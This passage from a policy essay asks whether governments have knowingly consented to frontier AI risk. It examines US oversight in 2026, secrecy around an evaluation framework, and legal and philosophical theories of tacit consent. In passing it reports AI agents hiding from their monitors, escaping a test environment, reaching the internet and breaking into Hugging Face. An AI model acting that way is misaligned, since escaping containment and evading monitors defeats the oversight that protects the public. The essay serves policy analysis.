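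American rules for medical research also require that participants be told of significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. By that standard, officials need regular updates to stay informed about frontier AI. An official who understood everything about OpenAI's models in April 2026, including the doubts about them, would have been out of date by the end of May, when the agents had a message board and a way onto the internet.

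Officials and developers both know that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, so a developer could argue that this standard is already met for the most important question. That is partly right, since critics can't blame companies for withholding a number that doesn't exist. But most of the evidence that would raise or lower a sensible person's estimate, such as agents that hide from their monitors or alerts that staff dismiss without proper review, starts out inside the companies, so developers may have seen much more of it than officials have.

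## Who in government knows, and do they understand it?

One official can know something about a model that the rest of the government does not. When officials recalled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, testers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, may have known a good deal about the model. Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives were asking the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations and its legal authority, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

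The people who know most about a model often have the least power over it. The American arrangement is similar to that of the town with the chemical plant, where an inspector might have read the pressure log while none of the councillors who vote had seen it.

| Official | What they can learn about a model | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester at CAISI | How it behaves in tests, sometimes before release | Report to superiors |
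| Director of the NSA | How well it hacks, if the developer submits it | Decide whether it counts as a covered frontier model |
| Commerce Secretary | Whatever testers and advisers pass on | Restrict foreigners' access under export rules |
| Member of Congress | Public sources, briefings, replies to letters | Vote on laws; compel evidence only with a committee's backing |
| Judge | What the parties to a case file | Order an agency to release records, if somebody sues |

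### Collective knowledge

Corporate law has had to decide whether an organisation can know something that none of its staff knows. In 1983 and 1984 a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing one teller several cheques at once, each for less than that sum. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but the bank did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, and others knew the remaining parts, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court approved that instruction in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), and lawyers call the principle behind it the collective knowledge doctrine. Without it, a company could escape its duties by making sure that no one person knew everything relevant.

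By this standard the American government has a lot of specific knowledge, because it knows whatever its testers, intelligence analysts and export officials know between them. That would help the developers' argument, which depends on officials knowing about particular models.

Other judges have been wary of the doctrine. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a contractor was accused of hiding conflicts of interest, and the appeals court in Washington would not let the government prove that the company knew its claims were false by adding up innocent facts from employees who had never compared them. One employee may have read the conflict rules and another may know about a business deal, without either seeing a conflict. Even in the Bank of New England case, which allowed facts to be pooled, the jury could convict only if it also found that the bank broke the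 law wilfully.

The doctrine also serves a different purpose from the one the developers need. Courts use it to blame organisations for failing to put facts together, and nobody infers from it that the bank had considered the matter and made a choice. Applied to a government, it would support holding the state responsible after a disaster, but it wouldn't show that anyone had weighed the risk beforehand. (It would also apply to OpenAI, whose separate teams had seen different warning signs by early July 2026.) For a decision to be informed, someone with the power to make it must have the relevant facts together.

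### The framework that the White House would not publish

The White House finished the framework for Executive Order 14409 by its August deadline but would not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework was not classified, though the benchmark and the threshold were. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

On 4 August officials went through the document with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among them. Only companies that took part would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the order does not require publication. Semafor reported that officials also told the companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework. People briefed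 at the meetings told Axios that the framework applies to models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities but does not clearly define the term.

The companies under review had therefore read the rules, but most of the legislators who might change them had not. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration with nine questions. They asked who judges a model's risk, by what criteria and under which laws, and offered to receive part of the answer in a classified annex. One of the five was Mark Warner, according to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). As vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, he has better access to secrets than nearly all of his colleagues. Letters like this are partly for show, and Warner may know more than he can say in public. But if he had to ask what the standards were,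 most members of Congress probably knew less than he did.

In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right also asked for the framework to be published (Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). They argued that Congress could not write good AI law without seeing it, and that secrecy favoured the largest companies. In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the text (Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

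Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies and White House offices on 1 September (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Protect Democracy (2026), its memorandum to the court, accused the executive branch of asserting "new, undisclosed authority" over frontier models. The White House science office soon produced 132 pages, nearly all redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that the government's chief technology officer and Kratsios, who runs the science office, had been involved.

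On 30 October the administration refused to release any of the key documents, despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) uses the government's own index to describe the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page Word document. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early. The government listed only a draft executive order from May to document its legal authority.

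The administration said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that a 2015 law protects shared cybersecurity information, and that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. It also claimed the usual privilege for internal deliberations. Some of this is persuasive. An attacker would like to know which power companies are still waiting for early access to a model that finds security flaws, and a developer that had the test questions could train its model to pass. Defenders of the secrecy also told Mitchell, of the Daily Signal, that the framework was still evolving.

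Critics replied that these reasons justify hiding the tests but not the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, said there might be good grounds to classify the benchmark but none to "hide how the program works". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists details that outsiders still can't find out, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Answering those questions would give an attacker very little. The security exemption that the government cited protects only classified material, but Constantin had reported in August that the framework was unclassified. Either officials classified it afterwards or the report was wrong.

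The critics seem right about the procedure. Secrecy confines whatever understanding the government has of these models to a few officials in the executive branch, and it prevents legislators from checking whether those officials have asked the right questions. Those officials aren't necessarily ignorant, and the NSA may understand the models very well.

### Changes at the testing centre

Much of the government's specific knowledge comes from CAISI. In June 2026 administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies implemented the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from the Wall Street Journal. The centre could still test models and share results with other agencies, so officials who already received the results lost nothing directly. Legislators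 lost a source they could read without a security clearance, and outside researchers lost the chance to find mistakes. The halt even covered findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, as Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Secretary. Publishing those findings seems unlikely to help hackers.

The centre also kept losing its leaders. According to Khanna, the administration ousted the AI researcher Collin Burns four days after he took over in April, and many people blamed the administration's hostility to his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July, the day before OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, also became the centre's acting director. The White House was also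 losing expertise. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross's head of policy was planning to leave, and that Cairncross's office and the Treasury were quarrelling over who should lead on AI. A White House spokesperson said that the two were working closely together.

By October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three of its senior officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. In November two former officials said that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the centre's findings might be altered or toned down to suit the industry, according to ABC News'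 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

Both groups have a point. Testers who report to the White House can reach decision-makers more directly, which is a sensible remedy for scattered knowledge. But the White House has also promoted the industry and built its policy around speed, so those testers may learn to soften bad news.

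### Staff and pay

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. When its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, she said that no other group in the American government could match its technical skill (Fortune (2025)). She was praising her own team, but if she was right, very few federal officials could have checked a developer's claims without its help. The centre has support from both parties. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) urged the administration to have it do more research. Kratsios told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, and the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte said it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

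Governments also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. The ordinary American federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, while Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the civil service but modest for the field. The rest of the British government finds hiring harder still. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled.

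### What legislators understand

When Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He knew of the warning but took it to be about unemployment. His understanding had changed by 2025, when he and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models for government evaluation of dangers including loss of control.

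There is little systematic evidence on how well legislators understand AI, and most of it predates the events of 2026. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Many felt unprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, although a majority supported regulating it. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment in which a think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislators about AI policy. Emails that told a story drew about as much interest as emails that offered expert information, and both drew more than neutral ones. But clicking on a link in an email doesn't show that a legislator understood the material.

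Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025. She estimated that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks. As a campaigner, she has reasons to find that politicians need briefing. But those who accept such meetings are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, which makes the figure more worrying. British MPs also have trouble with risk in general. When the Royal Statistical Society asked roughly 100 of them for the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, just over half answered correctly.

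Committees do better than individual members because they can question experts for months. In 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned that Britain's institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models. Better-educated ministers could not have solved that problem by themselves, since they can't understand test results they haven't received. Congress had its own expert advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it cut the office's funding in 1995.

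### Why governments seem not to mind

People who worry about AI have puzzled for years over why governments seem so relaxed about companies that openly try to build artificial general intelligence, when a company building a private nuclear arsenal would cause alarm. The most common explanation is that officials hear such plans as marketing. Another is incompetence, as with pandemic preparation, where governments knew after Covid what would help but did little of it. Officials may also expect progress to be gradual, so that no company gets a decisive lead and there is time to respond. Or they may treat these plans like other grand corporate ambitions, such as colonising Mars or replacing national currencies, where governments regulate the rocket launches and the fraud and wait to see whether the rest happens.

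These explanations describe officials in different states of mind. The incompetent official has not understood the warning, or has not acted on what he understood. An official who takes the warning for marketing understands it but doesn't believe it. One who expects gradual progress may know everything the developers know and judge it differently, and only this official gives the developers the informed permission they need. Legislators who have not seen the framework lack only information, so publishing it would help them at once. It would do little for a minister who can't follow a test report, and still less for a president who thinks the tests are part of a hoax.

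Some legislators understand the general danger and do not regard the present arrangement as a decision. In August 2026 a group of House members asked for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, writing that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent evaluation of the most advanced models and prompt reports of serious incidents. Obernolte's office presents the bill as protection against catastrophic risk.

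### The forecasts that officials could have used

Dismissing the companies' predictions as marketing would have misled an official over the past two years, even though it was a sensible rule. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July. Even Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by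 September.

A minister who relied on superforecasters would have expected too little of AI, and would have done better to believe the people with the most obvious reason to exaggerate. This is uncomfortable for anyone who advises governments, because superforecasters seem the ideal source for a cautious minister. They have no financial stake, and their accuracy is on record.

However, Todd scored predictions about capabilities and revenue, not catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, against 3% for the AI specialists. The same superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That error is a reason to trust their extinction estimate less, but it doesn't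 show that the true figure is higher, since someone can underestimate how fast models improve and still be right that people will keep control of them.

### Can an official who rejects the warning be informed?

Doctors assessing whether a patient can decide about treatment check whether she understands the information and whether she appreciates that it applies to her. Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso listed these as separate abilities in an influential 1988 article. A patient may be able to explain what gangrene is and what it does to people, and still not accept that she has it.

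Mary Northern was such a patient. In 1978, aged 72 and with gangrene in both feet, she told Tennessee judges that her feet were black with dirt. She wanted to live and to keep her feet. The court authorised amputation, but said it would have respected her refusal, however unreasonable, if she had accepted the facts of her condition.

In an English case from 1993, *Re C*, a patient with schizophrenia in a secure hospital also refused to have a gangrenous limb amputated. The surgeon gave him a 15% chance of surviving without the operation. The patient thought he would live, but accepted that he might die. Less drastic surgery had already removed the immediate danger when the judge upheld his refusal. Canada's Supreme Court stated the principle most clearly in *Starson v. Swayze* (2003). A patient need not agree with the diagnosis, but must be able to recognise the possibility that the condition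 affects him.

That standard suits officials fairly well. They would have to recognise that the warning might be true of the models companies are building under their authority, but they would not have to accept Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction. Kratsios meets the standard, since he argued against a pause without saying worries about control were baseless. Cairncross, who warned against overregulation in October (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*), may well meet it too. The president is harder to place, because he mocked the people giving the warnings and called for care in the same UN speech.

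Officials who doubt the warnings can fairly reply that disagreeing with experts is not ignorance, particularly when the experts disagree with one another. In 2024 a House of Lords committee took evidence from developers, academics and critics, and concluded that existential risk was almost certain not to materialise within three years and unlikely to within ten. The committee may be wrong, but it heard the case and gave reasons. The medical test is also a test of mental capacity, designed for patients whose illness distorts their beliefs. An official who plays down a danger because he wants to beat China is not ill, so calling him incompetent in the medical sense is just an insult.

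The reply works for disagreement about probabilities, such as the one between Hinton and LeCun. It doesn't work for plain facts, such as the condition of Mary Northern's feet. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. An official who knows this and still thinks a catastrophe very unlikely is disagreeing with the experts, but one who dismisses the incident as scaremongering has not appreciated what he was told. To tell which kind of official is in charge, outsiders would need to know what testers reported and how senior officials interpreted it, but the administration has published neither.

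## When does silence from someone who knows count as consent?

If a senior official has read the test reports, accepts that the danger may be real, and does nothing to stop the developer, the official's tolerance is informed. The developers' argument depends on more than informed tolerance, because its fourth premise is that a competent authority that knowingly permits a risk has consented to it, or nearly so. No government has expressly agreed to let a company risk a catastrophe, so any consent would have to be tacit.

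### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

John Locke used tacit consent to explain why people should obey governments they never agreed to join. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argues that only a person's own consent can subject him to any earthly power, but he counts owning land, lodging for a week, travelling on the highway, and even just being in the country as consent. The resulting obligation lasts only as long as the person enjoys the benefit, though, and nobody becomes a full member of a society without an express promise.

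On Locke's account, governments would easily count as consenting to frontier AI, since they tax AI companies and their officials use chatbots. But the account also counts people as consenting when they have no real choice, as David Hume pointed out in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He asked whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is really free to leave his country. Hume compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off, and who is then said to consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard.

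Locke and Hume were discussing whether citizens consent to governments. In the developers' argument, the government is the silent party and a private company claims its consent. That weakens the comparison with Hume's passenger, who was carried onto the ship asleep, because a government has lawyers and police it can use against a company in its territory.

But Hume also said that implied consent is possible only where someone thinks the matter depends on his choice, and this does apply to governments. Some officials believe that nobody can stop AI. They may be wrong, but while they believe it, their inaction is resignation rather than consent. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who already knows a country's ruler and laws when he settles there. Few officials know that much about a frontier model before they accept it.

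### Simmons's five conditions

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the American philosopher A. John Simmons defines consent as giving someone a special right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. The person consenting also takes on a duty not to interfere. He holds that consent must be intentional, knowing and voluntary. Tacit consent is no weaker than spoken consent and differs only in that the person expresses it by staying silent.

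In Simmons's example, a chairman ends a board meeting by announcing that the next one will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have consented to the change and must attend on Tuesday. Simmons draws from cases like this five conditions for silence to count as consent. He illustrates the last two with a chairman who asks anyone with an objection to show it by cutting off an arm at the elbow. Silence at that meeting would not be consent. At the first meeting, a member who kept quiet only because he was nervous of the chairman, or feared losing a lift to the station, would still have consented.

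| Simmons's condition | Governments and frontier AI | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The silent party knows that consent is at issue | Officials know that companies are building the technology, but in most countries nobody has asked them to authorise it | Mostly not |
| There is a clear period for objecting, and a known way to do it | Frontier development in general has none. An American preview lasts up to 30 days if a developer offers one, but the order sets out no way to object. China reviews public chatbots before launch | Only for some releases |
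| The silent party knows when the period ends | Release dates are visible. Training and internal deployment go on continuously, often without any announcement | Mostly not |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | American officials stopped two models within hours in June 2026. Passing a law takes far longer, and most countries have no frontier developer to regulate | For a few governments |
| Objecting would not bring extreme harm on the objector | American officials fear losing a lead over China | Disputed |

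The first failure is the most serious. Suppose the chairman had held his meetings on Tuesdays for three years without ever announcing the change. Members who noticed and said nothing might have been negligent, but they would not have given him the right to move the meeting, because he never asked for it.

Simmons allows an exception when the silent party confirms that it meant its silence as consent. The nearest thing to a confirmation is the statement by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that worries about control are no reason to pause development. He was explaining why the United States would not stop the companies, and did not say that it had authorised the risk or would share responsibility for the result.

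A developer could object that Simmons's conditions for consent are too strict. He wanted to show that most citizens have never consented to their governments, and strict conditions suited that purpose. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends a looser reading of Locke, in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which evidence can overturn. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Both were writing about citizens, but either version would help developers if it also applied to governments, because a government that knows of a danger and never objects would count as consenting until someone showed otherwise.

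But there is plenty of evidence to overturn the presumption of consent. The governments at Bletchley called for urgent study of the risk. Britain's foreign secretary has said that companies cannot be left to prevent disaster on their own, and members of Congress have written that Congress completely failed to respond. The presumption is most plausible for the American executive, which has dissented least.

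### When silence binds a state

Silence counts as acceptance more readily in international law than it does for Simmons, sometimes even when nobody has asked a question. The classic case concerns the temple of Preah Vihear, on a cliff at the border between Cambodia and Thailand. Under a 1904 treaty between France, which then ruled Cambodia, and Siam, as Thailand was then called, the border there was supposed to follow the watershed. Siam lacked the means to map it and asked French officers to do so. One of their eleven maps put the temple on the Cambodian side.

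The French printed about 160 sets of these maps and gave Siam fifty in 1908. Prince Damrong, the interior minister, thanked them and asked for fifteen more for his provincial governors. Nobody in the Siamese government objected to the border on the map, then or for many years afterwards. When the dispute reached court half a century later, Thailand argued that only minor officials had seen the maps and that any acceptance was based on a mistake about the watershed.

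The International Court of Justice (1962) awarded the temple to Cambodia. It agreed that the map had no binding force when the French produced it, but held that the circumstances called for the Siamese to react within a reasonable time and that they had acquiesced by staying silent. The judges quoted a Latin maxim that someone who is silent seems to consent if he ought to have spoken and could have. They found that ministers had seen the maps, and added that if Siam had shown them only to minor officials, it did so at its own risk. They also held that a state could not plead a mistake that it could have avoided or that the circumstances should have alerted it to.

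The precedent strongly favors developers. Governments have had the UN panel's warning since July 2026, and a ministry that leaves a test report with junior staff does so at its own risk. If a catastrophe followed, the ministry could not easily claim that it had misunderstood.

However, the Siamese had the map itself, with the border drawn on it. A government that has signed the Bletchley Declaration but never seen a developer's test results is more like one that knows only that the French have been making maps. Being on notice gave it a reason to ask for the results, so if it didn't ask, it can't use not knowing them as an excuse. But that doesn't mean it accepted what the results would have shown.

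The Gulf of Maine case of 1984 turned out differently. Canada and the United States disagreed over a sea boundary, mainly because of Georges Bank, a rich fishing ground. In the 1960s Canada had issued oil exploration permits for the part it claimed, and it argued that the Americans had accepted a median line by not protesting. It relied partly on a letter from a Mr Hoffman at the US Bureau of Land Management. The judges defined acquiescence as tacit recognition, shown by conduct that "the other party may interpret as consent" (quoted by Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law).

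The International Court of Justice (1984) did not find consent in this case. American conduct had been inconsistent, but Hoffman, a US official, had been doing a technical job, and nothing showed that his government had adopted the median line. By four votes to one, the court drew its own boundary, which divided Georges Bank between Canada and the United States.

A tester at CAISI who knows what a model can do is in much the same position as Hoffman. A developer that shares an alarming result with a testing unit can't assume that the government has accepted the danger. It would have a better claim if it had formally sent the result to a minister, as the French sent their maps, and waited for an answer.

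The International Law Commission (2018), a United Nations body of legal experts, concluded that a state's failure to react to a practice shows that it accepts the practice as lawful only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. To be in that position, the state must have known of the practice and had the time and ability to act. If the practice was public enough, that knowledge must be assumed. A state may also have another explanation for its inaction. The commission did not count going along with a practice out of political convenience as evidence that a state accepts it as lawful.

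By this test, the United States could have reacted to what the public knew about frontier AI, and the Hugging Face breach was as strong a reason to react as any. It could not have reacted to the warning signs inside OpenAI that the company disclosed only weeks later. A country with no testing institute and no developers has had even less opportunity to react. Even the American government can attribute its restraint to competition with China rather than consent.

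These cases are only analogies. France and Siam were sovereign states, and neither could make law for the other, so each had to object or risk losing its claim. Both also needed to know where the border was. A company is subject to its government's laws, and it knows that a legislature can ban next year what it ignored this year. The rule that makes a border permanent after decades of silence therefore gives a company no permanent right to keep taking a risk. In this respect, consent to risk is more like consent to medical treatment, which a patient can withdraw. The law of acquiescence might fit better between governments, for instance if Brazil never protested against what Washington allows American companies to do, but the commission's requirement of knowledge would be a serious obstacle there too.

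### The order that Trump postponed

The American government came close to breaking its silence in May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the banking industry. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, had urgently called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model's hacking abilities. Officials then drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May.

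President Trump called off the order a few hours beforehand. He told journalists that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). He added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

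There may have been other reasons for the postponement. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported that several chief executives could not make the ceremony. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, wrote that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who used to advise Senate Democrats, told Binkley and O'Brien that the reversal showed fractures within the administration.

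The draft that Trump thought might be a blocker was a voluntary framework for companies to share new models before release, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). On 2 June Trump privately signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409. The main change cut the government's early look at a model from 90 days to a maximum of 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

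Otherwise, little had changed. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found it nearly identical to the draft Trump had postponed. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had prevailed on the delay but lost the larger dispute.

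This is some of the best evidence that the American government made a deliberate decision about frontier AI. The draft grew out of concern about a particular model, so at least some officials had specific knowledge. The president had an alternative and gave a reason for not choosing it. Two days earlier, Vance had told reporters that the administration was trying to "balance that safety against innovation".

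But this decision was narrower than the consent developers need. Trump was choosing how long his officials could examine a model before trusted partners got it, and he settled for a third of the time. He was not choosing whether companies could go on building frontier AI, which was already assumed in both versions. A patient who asks the surgeon to keep the explanation short may still give valid consent, but has chosen to be less informed.

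### Does a race make permission unfree?

If the fear of China left American officials with no real choice, their permission would be no more valid as consent than the silence of Simmons's board members, who lose an arm if they object. Officials who say they have no choice can't also claim to have approved the risk. It would also be hard for developers to treat a government's failure to stop them as free consent if they say that nobody can risk stopping.

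A choice can be free even when the alternatives are bad. A patient with gangrene may have to choose between amputation and death, yet doctors rightly accept her consent to the operation. The disease limits her options, but nobody is using it to make her agree, whereas a robber threatens his victim in order to get her wallet. Competition with China is more like the disease, because China is not threatening the United States to make it permit OpenAI's research. In that sense, American permission is the kind of hard choice governments ordinarily make about weapons and wars.

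If competition meant that a government's permission wasn't freely given, the same would be true in Beijing, where officials can point to the American lead. Each government's behaviour would then excuse the other's, and neither would be responsible for the race. That can't be right while both could propose limits that bind them equally. A government that hasn't seriously tried to negotiate a way out of the race has a weak claim that the race left it no choice. Trump had met Xi Jinping at a summit, with American technology executives in attendance, only a week before he postponed the order.

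Pressure matters more when the supposed consent is silent. The patient with gangrene says yes, so the doctor knows what she has decided. If she had said nothing, and objecting would have had serious consequences for her, the doctor could not tell whether she agreed or was afraid to object. This is why Simmons's last condition is reasonable for silence, even though people can give valid spoken consent in desperate situations. Fear of China therefore would not invalidate an explicit American authorisation of frontier AI, if there ever is one, but it makes the absence of a ban much weaker evidence of approval.

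How much someone loses by objecting also depends on the objection. If the United States halted frontier development alone, it might well lose its lead, and officials who think the leader will dominate the world would see that as an extreme harm. A voluntary 90-day preview would have done far less harm, closer to an inconvenience than a severe loss. Trump himself called the American lead "very substantial", so it is hard to see how the draft could have endangered it.

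### The developers' part in the race

Consent is a weaker defense for someone who created the pressure behind it. A surgeon who had infected a patient's foot could not defend himself by producing her signed consent form. American contract law makes a similar distinction. A person forced to sign a contract by the other party's improper threat can usually cancel it. But the contract can stand if the threat came from an outsider and the other party acted in good faith and had no reason to know about the threat.

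Developers helped start the race to build powerful AI, though they did not create the rivalry between the United States and China. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December, and in 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Each new entrant gave the others a reason to hurry. The companies may also have influenced officials by lobbying about Chinese competition.

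Suppose the chemical company tells the council that a rival will open a plant across the county line if the council closes this one. That may be true, and telling someone a relevant truth is not a threat. But if the company has spent ten years racing the rival to build bigger plants, the council is right to ask how much of the pressure the company itself created. The warning also gives the council a reason to talk to the neighbouring county, and a company that wanted the council to consent freely should welcome those talks.

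By this standard, some developers behave better than others, and the same company may behave better at some times than at others. Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards, which would ease the pressure on everyone. A developer that asks for shared limits and gets none can more credibly say it was caught in the race than one that cites China only when a new rule is proposed. But both are partly responsible for their own government's fear of losing.

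### Promotion as approval

The best case for consent rests on governments' actions as well as their silence. Governments can legislate whenever they choose. They have known of the danger since at least the Bletchley summit three years ago, and the United States has spent that time helping the industry grow. In Trump's June order, the government says it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and makes promoting AI national policy. The president has appeared with AI executives at the White House and abroad.

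The government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The June order directs officials to help other agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to the most capable hacking models where appropriate. The people who wrote that instruction wanted somebody to build such models.

Simmons says conduct like this can "imply consent" without being an act of consent. Some such acts make sense only if the person is ready to consent, like a long speech on why only an idiot would refuse. Others bind a person as if he had consented. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions, although he never agreed to, because he has chosen to take part and enjoy the game's benefits. A government that promotes frontier AI, buys it and boasts of leading the world in it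 would be in a weak position to complain that the developers had wronged it.

This seems to me the developers' strongest argument, and it would justify a good deal of impatience with officials who act surprised.

 That argument settles what the government may complain about, however, and the people exposed to the risk never joined the game.

Approval is also different from consent. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of his 1976 article, distinguishes consent as an attitude from consent as an act. A board member who hates the new date but is too embarrassed to object alone has still consented to it. Your neighbour may admire the plans for your extension, but that doesn't grant you planning permission. Trump's enthusiasm for AI is an attitude. It shows that he would probably authorise frontier development if asked, but nobody gains a right from what he would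 have said.

Buying a product is also limited evidence of consent. The Pentagon does not agree to whatever a company trains next just by paying for today's model. Sigal Samuel makes the same point about people who use ChatGPT for copy-editing.

### What nobody has forbidden

In a liberal state, people need no permission to do what the law does not forbid. Even Thomas Hobbes, who defended absolute sovereignty, wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that subjects are free to act where the law is silent. On this view, a government that has passed no law against frontier AI has left companies with a freedom they already had, rather than authorising the technology.

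Simmons defines consent as giving someone a right to act where he was not free to act before. If American law already left OpenAI free to train its models, the government's silence gave the company no new right, and so was not consent. According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that people consent only if they believe that their action or inaction will change what someone else may or must do. A legislator who never gets round to an AI bill has no such belief, so that silence is not consent under Raz's view either.

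Trump's June order fits this view well. It disclaims any power to create a mandatory licence, so no official has to say yes at any point in the process. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Almost every executive order includes that clause, so it reveals little about AI policy, but it means a developer can't treat the order as a promise.

Under the liberal reply, developers don't have to show that anyone agreed to their work before they start it. But they can't pass responsibility for it to the state, because the state's silence was never an authorisation. Similarly, if no by-law forbids the chemical plant, its owner may open it without asking the council, but if it explodes, he can't claim that the council had accepted the risk.

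One objection is that the presumption of liberty suits only conduct that endangers nobody else. A government has a duty to protect people from serious danger, so knowingly failing to act is a choice it must answer for. Lazar and Pascal meant this when they said that societies were choosing by default. The objection is sound, but the government's blame does not make the company innocent. A lifeguard who watches one swimmer hold another under water has failed in his duty, but he has not given the attacker permission.

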